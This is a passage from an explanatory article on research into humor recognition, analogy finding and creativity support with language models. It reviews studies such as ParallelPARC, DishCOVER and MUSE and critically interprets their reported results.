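| Dad jokes | 69 | 94 | 68 | 71 |
| Headlines | 65 | 56 | 97 | 62 |
| One-liners | 64 | 51 | 67 | 95 |

Mistral scored above 90% on the kind of humor it had trained on and between 51 and 75% on the others. Training on dad jokes helped with all the other kinds, but they helped little with dad jokes. The researchers also trained the models on mixtures of datasets, keeping the total number of examples the same. Using two datasets instead of one raised accuracy on unseen humor by 3 points for LLaMA-2 and 2 for Mistral. A third dataset added 1 point for LLaMA-2 and nothing for Mistral.

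Turgeman and colleagues conclude that some skill carries over from one type of humor to another, but unevenly, and that complex types may need their own training. They think skill transfers poorly to dad jokes because these are the most complex type, and that training on dad jokes helps with other types because they cover the widest range of humor.

The way the researchers built the sets may also explain much of this pattern. A model can do well on the headlines by learning to tell *The Onion*, a satirical publication, from ordinary news outlets. This doesn't help with the dad jokes, because the researchers used lower-rated jokes as the unfunny examples and matched them to the funny ones in style, content and length. A model trained on dad jokes therefore has fewer such shortcuts and has to learn something closer to humor. The Amazon questions, which also transferred well, are similar because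 the funny and serious ones come from the same site. Breadth is a less convincing explanation, because the researchers expected the broader types of humor to be more varied, but the dad jokes and Amazon questions turned out to be the least varied of the four sets.

### Getting the joke and liking it

Early LLMs could often explain a familiar joke but easily went wrong on a new version of it. *Harm or Humor* (2026) summarizes research from 2023 to 2025 in which small changes in wording could break a model's apparent understanding. *Pun Unintended* (2025) describes one way to test for this, which is to replace the key word of a pun with a synonym and check whether the model detects that the pun no longer works.

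By 2025 the best models understood most jokes of the kind Shahaf had studied ten years earlier. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), again with Mankoff as a co-author, asked models to explain about 300 captioned cartoons from written descriptions of the pictures. The researchers listed the points that a correct explanation must include, but did not assess whether the joke was good. OpenAI's o3 included 87.5% of the points, though this figure is probably a little high because the program that graded the answers tended to be lenient. Of the 100 points that models missed most often, o3 included just under 60%. One of the 100 was the double meaning in "I love his bedtime routine", said of a baby leaning out of its crib toward a microphone.

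Understanding a joke and knowing whether people will like it are different skills. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), another paper with Mankoff, tested both. Asked to pick a cartoon's caption from five options, which requires getting the joke, o3 was right 83% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary people. Asked which of two captions the crowd preferred, it was right only 63% of the time, slightly less often than the same people.

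The researchers' own model, which had the opposite strengths, was trained on material about caption writing, worked examples of how captions resolve what is odd in a picture, and the crowd's preferences. It scored 76% on predicting the crowd's choices but only 69% on matching, well below o3. A model can therefore be better at predicting which captions people prefer even if it is worse at interpreting the jokes.

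The 63% for o3 can't be compared directly with Shahaf's 64% from 2015, because the two tests used different pairs and the 2015 test left out those on which people disagreed. Some of the newer pairs are hard for anyone. When the crowd had ranked one caption in the 30s and the other in the low 300s, both fairly good results, o3 scored 55% and a professional caption writer scored 40%, although the same professional had a perfect score on the two easier tests.

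Explanations also go wrong when a model lacks information. For *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026), researchers checked 31 LLM-written explanations of jokes in transcripts and accepted 17. Of the other 14, seven failed because context was missing and five because the joke depended on something other than the words. The model often made up a full explanation anyway.

Even a correct explanation of a joke may reveal little about how the model came to understand it. *Jokes Aside* (2026) argues that LLMs in general can produce and understand humor but can't yet help people see how they do it. That matters because Shahaf's second reason for studying soft concepts was to learn about human thinking. Her 2015 classifier captured far less about jokes than an LLM does, but people can inspect its features, and a caption writer can still use its findings about proper names and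 late punchlines.

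## Finding analogies and supporting creativity

Two things are structurally analogous if their parts relate to one another in the same way, however different they look. In her European grant proposal, as CORDIS records it, Shahaf gives the example of the Wright brothers designing a steerable aircraft by analogy with twisting a cardboard box. Twisting a long, open-ended box tilts its top and bottom one way at one end and the opposite way at the other. A biplane's wings can twist in the same way, giving one side more lift so that the aircraft banks into a turn.

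A keyword search for ways to steer an aircraft would mostly return other aircraft, since a description of a box wouldn't contain the search terms. People have a similar weakness because, as Hope and colleagues note, human memory tends to bring up things that look alike on the surface. One car mechanic did make a distant connection, inventing a device to help with difficult births after watching a YouTube video about getting a cork out of a wine bottle.

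### Separating purpose from mechanism

Programs could already compare structures in the 1980s, but someone first had to translate each item into logical statements. This can take tens of hours for a complex item, so nobody could do it for millions of patents. In their 2017 paper *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining*, Hope and colleagues used much less structure, describing each product only by its purpose (what it is for) and its mechanism (how it works).

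They used 8,500 product ideas from Quirky, a website where people submitted inventions, often in a few untidy phrases. Each description went to four Mechanical Turk workers, who saw two copies side by side and marked the words about purpose in one and the words about mechanism in the other.

The researchers then turned each marked word into a vector, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. For each product, they averaged the vectors of the five most distinctive purpose words, then did the same for mechanism. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word, to predict both averages from the description alone, so new products needed no marking. For a yogurt maker, the words closest to the predicted purpose included "food" and "concentrate", and those closest to the predicted mechanism included "heat", "pump" and "steel".

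With two vectors per product, a program can look for the same purpose achieved in a different way. Given product i, it finds the product j that

minimizes d_p(pᵢ, pⱼ), subject to d_m(mᵢ, mⱼ) ≥ threshold,

where d_p is the distance between two purpose vectors and d_m the distance between two mechanism vectors.

As a hypothetical example, one product is a frozen-gel sleeve that keeps a water bottle cool, and another is a porous clay jar that keeps butter cool as water evaporates from its walls. They have similar purposes but very different mechanisms, so a search for analogies to the sleeve should find the jar. A keyword search would be more likely to find a frozen-gel wrap for sore knees, which has the same mechanism as the sleeve but wouldn't help someone looking for another way to keep a drink cool.

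Hope and colleagues first checked the vectors against pairs of products that crowd workers had labeled as analogies. Of the 1% of pairs the program ranked most similar in purpose and mechanism together, 70% had this label, compared with 63% for the best word-matching method. In the top 25%, the figures were 48% and 44%. The gains were small partly because workers had often labeled superficially similar products as analogies, which favors word matching.

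### Better ideas from distant products

The more important test was whether the analogies helped people invent things. Thirty-eight Mechanical Turk workers redesigned existing products, such as a phone case that also charges the phone. They had one minute to think alone, then six minutes with 12 other products as inspiration. Each worker did this three times, with a different source of inspirations each time. For the analogies, the program grouped products by purpose and chose the ones whose mechanisms differed most from one another.

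Five graduate students judged the 749 ideas. A good idea had to achieve the same purpose as the original product through a different mechanism and be feasible with existing technology. The table covers the nine products that appeared with all three sources.

| Source of inspirations | Good according to at least 2 of 5 judges | Good according to at least 3 of 5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Similar purpose, different mechanisms | 46% | 38% |
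| Random products | 37% | 22% |
| Keyword-style search | 30% | 21% |

Keyword-style search did no better than random products, probably because it returned products similar to the one participants already had. For the charging case, it found other phone products. The analogy program found a suit that generates electricity through pulleys as the wearer moves, and one participant who saw it proposed a phone case powered by movement.

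The size of the benefit is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and between products, the researchers estimated that the chance of a good idea, by the two-judge standard, was 71% with analogies and 28% with keyword search. The 95% interval for the 71% estimate runs from 48 to 87%. The definition of a good idea also suited the method, because an idea needed a new mechanism and the program had picked its products for their varied mechanisms. Ideas had to be useful as well as new to count as good, so the gain wasn't only in novelty. But the judges gave a single verdict on novelty, usefulness and feasibility, so their ratings can't reveal any trade-off among the three.

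In "Scaling up analogical innovation with crowds and AI", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2019, Shahaf, Kittur and colleagues proposed a broader program that would divide the work of analogy among many people and machines instead of leaving it to one inventor. In "Scaling Creative Inspiration with Fine-Grained Functional Aspects of Ideas" (2021), Hope, Tamari and colleagues described each product by several separate purposes and mechanisms, and linked them in a network.

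*Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine* (2022) applied the approach to scientific papers. Users liked finding papers that Google Scholar would not have shown them, but they tended to reject unfamiliar papers before working out how they might help. "People expect less friction," one participant said. A search engine that returns distant analogies must therefore also give people a reason to read them.

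### The aims of the European project

According to CORDIS, Shahaf's European project, "Scaling Up Innovation through Analogy Mining", aims to develop representations of ideas that make analogies easy to compare, to give its programs common sense and the ability to abstract, and to help people adapt an analogy to the problem they started with.

Representations have received the most attention. One example is FAME, a 2023 program by Shahar Jacob, Shani and Shahaf. According to *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it uses a language model to extract the relations within each of two things, then searches for the best match between their parts. Common sense and abstraction are central to Shahaf's 2025 work on patents, described below. Adaptation has advanced least. The patent system supplies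 an inspiration, but the user still has to turn it into a solution.

### ParallelPARC

Research on analogy also needed better tests. Most existing tests used word pairs, and collections of analogous full paragraphs had at most 18 examples. With support from the European grant, Sultan, Bitton, Shahaf and colleagues used LLMs to write many more examples in *ParallelPARC* (2024).

When the researchers simply asked GPT-3.5 for two analogous scientific processes, it repeated itself and chose very similar topics. So they gave it one process, such as how a solar panel works, and a broad field in which to find another. In the first step, the model named an analogous process and listed the relations the two shared. For solar panels and photosynthesis, one shared relation was that sunlight powers an electric current in the panel and chemical reactions in the plant. In the second step, the model turned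 the list into a paragraph.

The researchers estimated that fewer than 30% of the results were real analogies. GPT-4 helped pick out the likely ones, and crowd workers checked them. The final test set contains the 310 pairs accepted by all three of their assigned workers.

To create the hard distractors, GPT-4 listed the events in a paragraph, swapped two that depend on each other and rewrote the text. For example, a true analogy compares a bat's echolocation with a submarine's sonar. The distractor keeps the same entities and actions but gets the causal order wrong, because the submarine interprets the echo before it sends out the sound.

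GPT-4 and groups of three crowd workers then judged whether pairs of paragraphs were analogous, first without examples and then after seeing some of their own mistakes. These are their accuracies, in percent:

| Type of pair | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, after mistakes | People, no examples | People, after mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 95.2 | 86.5 | 58 | 95 |
| Random paragraphs | 92.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |
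| Distractors | 34.8 | 40.7 | 100 | 80 |
| All pairs | 79.5 | 78 | 79 | 92.5 |

Sultan and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 performed equally well at first, but after light guidance people led the best model by about 13 points. The more interesting result is that people learned from their mistakes and GPT-4 did not.

People's perfect score on distractors before guidance is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also rejected 42% of the true analogies. After guidance, they got two distractors wrong out of only ten. The multiple-choice version is better evidence because nobody can do well on it by rejecting everything. With distractors among the options, people chose correctly on 96% of 50 questions and GPT-4 on 83% of 310. When GPT-4 was wrong, it had almost always chosen a distractor. But some people may have rejected the submarine paragraph as false without comparing it with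 the bat, because they noticed that a submarine can't interpret an echo it hasn't yet produced.

### Later tests of analogy

Newer models have outscored people on at least one kind of analogy, the letter-string problem, in which a solver sees one string change into another and must apply the same change to a new string. Researchers scramble the alphabet so that models can't rely on familiar sequences, and in 2024 this still made GPT-4 much less accurate. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.4 solved 99% of such problems, and 97% of a harder set on which people in an earlier study had scored 51.5%. The weakest of the five models they tested, GLM-5.3, solved 29.5% of the harder set. All the problems used the same scrambled alphabet and six simple rules.

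Analogies between distant subjects have been harder for models. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping*, Khojasteh and colleagues cite story tests on which LLMs did as well as people when the two stories looked alike, but often did worse than random guessing when the stories looked different. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, based 200 colored-grid puzzles on real things and events, such as melting ice or rings dropping onto a column. Undergraduates gave the right answer 58% of the time, with one attempt each. GPT 5.2, the best of the four models tested, solved 48% of the puzzles with up to 12 attempts at each. Finding the analogy seemed to matter. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always identified the pulley and solved 67% of them, while GPT 5.2 never identified it and solved none. Stronger models than these four now exist.

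*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) reports that LLMs did better than people on average at completing word analogies, mainly because people gave many weak answers as well as good ones. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, most of the LLMs' advantage disappeared.

### The wording of a prompt

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan, Shahaf and colleagues (2024) showed that paraphrasing an instruction can also change a model's score and its rank among other models. They argued that researchers should test each model with many versions of the same instruction.

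Suppose that, with three versions of an instruction, model A scores 80%, 60% and 40%, and model B scores 65%, 65% and 62%. A researcher who used only the first version would prefer A, and one who used only the third would prefer B. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for measuring how robust a model is, which favors B, 64% to 60%. A company building a product can choose its own wording, so it should compare the models' best scores, which favors A.

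ParallelPARC is less vulnerable to this problem than many tests because Sultan and colleagues tried several prompts when showing GPT-4 its mistakes and found similar overall accuracy. Shahaf's next paper with Mizrahi took the advice further.

### Recombining recipes

Mizrahi, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Cooking Up Creativity*, wanted a program to combine ideas instead of words. They built DishCOVER, which invents recipes by blending two existing ones. GPT-4o first turns each recipe into a tree, with ingredients at the tips and cooking steps where the branches meet. Another program finds the smallest set of changes that would turn one tree into the other, then makes only some of them. Blending lasagna and chocolate pie, for example, may produce a chocolate lasagna with basil. Because the program makes as few changes as possible, an ingredient used as a topping tends to remain one.

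DishCOVER next removes ingredients that clash, judging by how many flavor molecules they share, and ranks the remaining recipes by novelty. The novelty of finding an ingredient or step e′ in a recipe that contains e is

idf_e(e′) = log(N_e / df_e(e′)),

where N_e is the number of known recipes with e and df_e(e′) is the number with both. If 400 recipes contain mango and 200 of those also contain sugar, sugar scores log 2, or about 0.7. If only two contain broccoli, broccoli scores log 200, or about 5.3. The program adds up the highest scores, and GPT-4o writes out the winning trees as recipes.

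The researchers compared DishCOVER with GPT-4o alone. To make the comparison fair, they tried 100 prompts for GPT-4o in each experiment and kept one that consistently produced creative recipes. They recruited 48 people online for their cooking experience, and five of them rated each recipe, usually from a short summary.

| | DishCOVER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Blending two given dishes: valuable recipes | 80% | 82% |
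| Blending two given dishes: average novelty | 3.53 | 3.15 |
| Any creative recipe: valuable recipes | 85% | 98% |
| Any creative recipe: average novelty | 3.61 | 3.14 |

A recipe counted as "valuable" if raters found it sensible and appealing enough, and the novelty averages include only valuable recipes. When both systems had to blend the same two dishes, DishCOVER's recipes were more novel and nearly as valuable. When the systems could invent anything, 15% of DishCOVER's recipes failed the value test, compared with 2% of the other system's. The raters only read the recipes, and a recipe that reads well may taste bad.

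GPT-4o's main weakness was repetition. Asked to combine muffins with orange salad, it always suggested baking muffins, making a salad and serving them together. In the open task, it put smoked paprika in 56% of its recipes, compared with under 0.4% of the recipes in the original collection. Selection may explain some of DishCOVER's lead in that task, since the researchers chose its 100 recipes for high novelty from a pool of 5,000, while GPT-4o's 100 came from a single chat.

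### Inspiration from patents

*Finding your MUSE* (Sweed, Hakim and colleagues, 2025) returned to helping people produce their own ideas, rather than having a program produce them as in *Cooking Up Creativity*. MUSE stands for "Mining Unexpected Solutions Engine", and Shahaf is the paper's senior author.

The system uses a network of problems and solutions taken from 500,000 US patents. Language models were useful because patents often leave out common-sense knowledge. A patent for an airbag, for example, may never mention cars or accidents. GPT-3 wrote short descriptions of what each invention was for, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions together. They then linked specific problems to more general ones using a model that tests whether one sentence implies another, as wanting to protect plants implies wanting to protect an organism. The 2021 network had only recorded which purposes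 and mechanisms occurred together.

To find an inspiration, MUSE moves up one or two levels to a more general problem and then down to a different specific one. Someone who wants to protect plants from the sun could go up to protecting organisms from the sun and down to protecting skin, which suggests sunscreen for plants. (It already exists.)

Sixty-one people recruited online had 15 minutes to think of creative ways to seal a leak or cool a room. One group had no help, and the other three saw MUSE's inspirations in different formats. Judges marked each idea as feasible or not and rated the feasible ones as well known, uncommon or very novel. Three judges rated 20 ideas together as a trial, and then a single judge rated each remaining idea.

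The most successful format was a full sentence explaining how a mechanism solved a problem. Among people who saw these sentences, 75% of ideas were creative, meaning feasible and at least uncommon, compared with 49% among people who had no help. They averaged 4.1 creative ideas each, compared with 3.4 for people who had no help and 2.6 for people who saw only lists of problems and mechanisms.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding infeasible ideas. Feasible ideas made up 83% of the total with sentences and 63% without help. Very novel ideas made up 32% with sentences and 25% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. As a share of feasible ideas, that is roughly 39% and 40%, so MUSE did not make a feasible idea more likely to be very novel.

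The difference in creative ideas (p = 0.004) is also less certain than it appears. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the researchers chose the sentence format for the statistical test because it had done best of the three. A new experiment with that format alone would be more convincing.

### Statements about LLMs

Shahaf's published statements about what LLMs can do are joint positions from co-authored papers. In March 2024, in *ParallelPARC*, she and her co-authors called adapting to new situations through analogy "an ability that current AI systems still lack". Their results were more mixed, since GPT-4 had matched people who had no guidance. The results on the distractors support a narrower claim, that GPT-4 gave too little weight to the order of events.

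In April 2025, Mizrahi and colleagues wrote that LLMs "excel at countless tasks, yet struggle with creativity". They attributed this to training on existing text, which leads models to follow familiar patterns. That September, in *Finding your MUSE*, Sweed and colleagues wrote that LLMs "have shown emergent capabilities of analogical reasoning" and that this raised "exciting possibilities" for future work. But they suggested that even the best LLMs might be limited in producing truly new solutions.

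That doubt was based partly on a small trial of GPT-4o, a model now more than two years old. The model proposed 14 ways to seal a leak or cool a room. Eight were feasible, and all 14 could already be found online.
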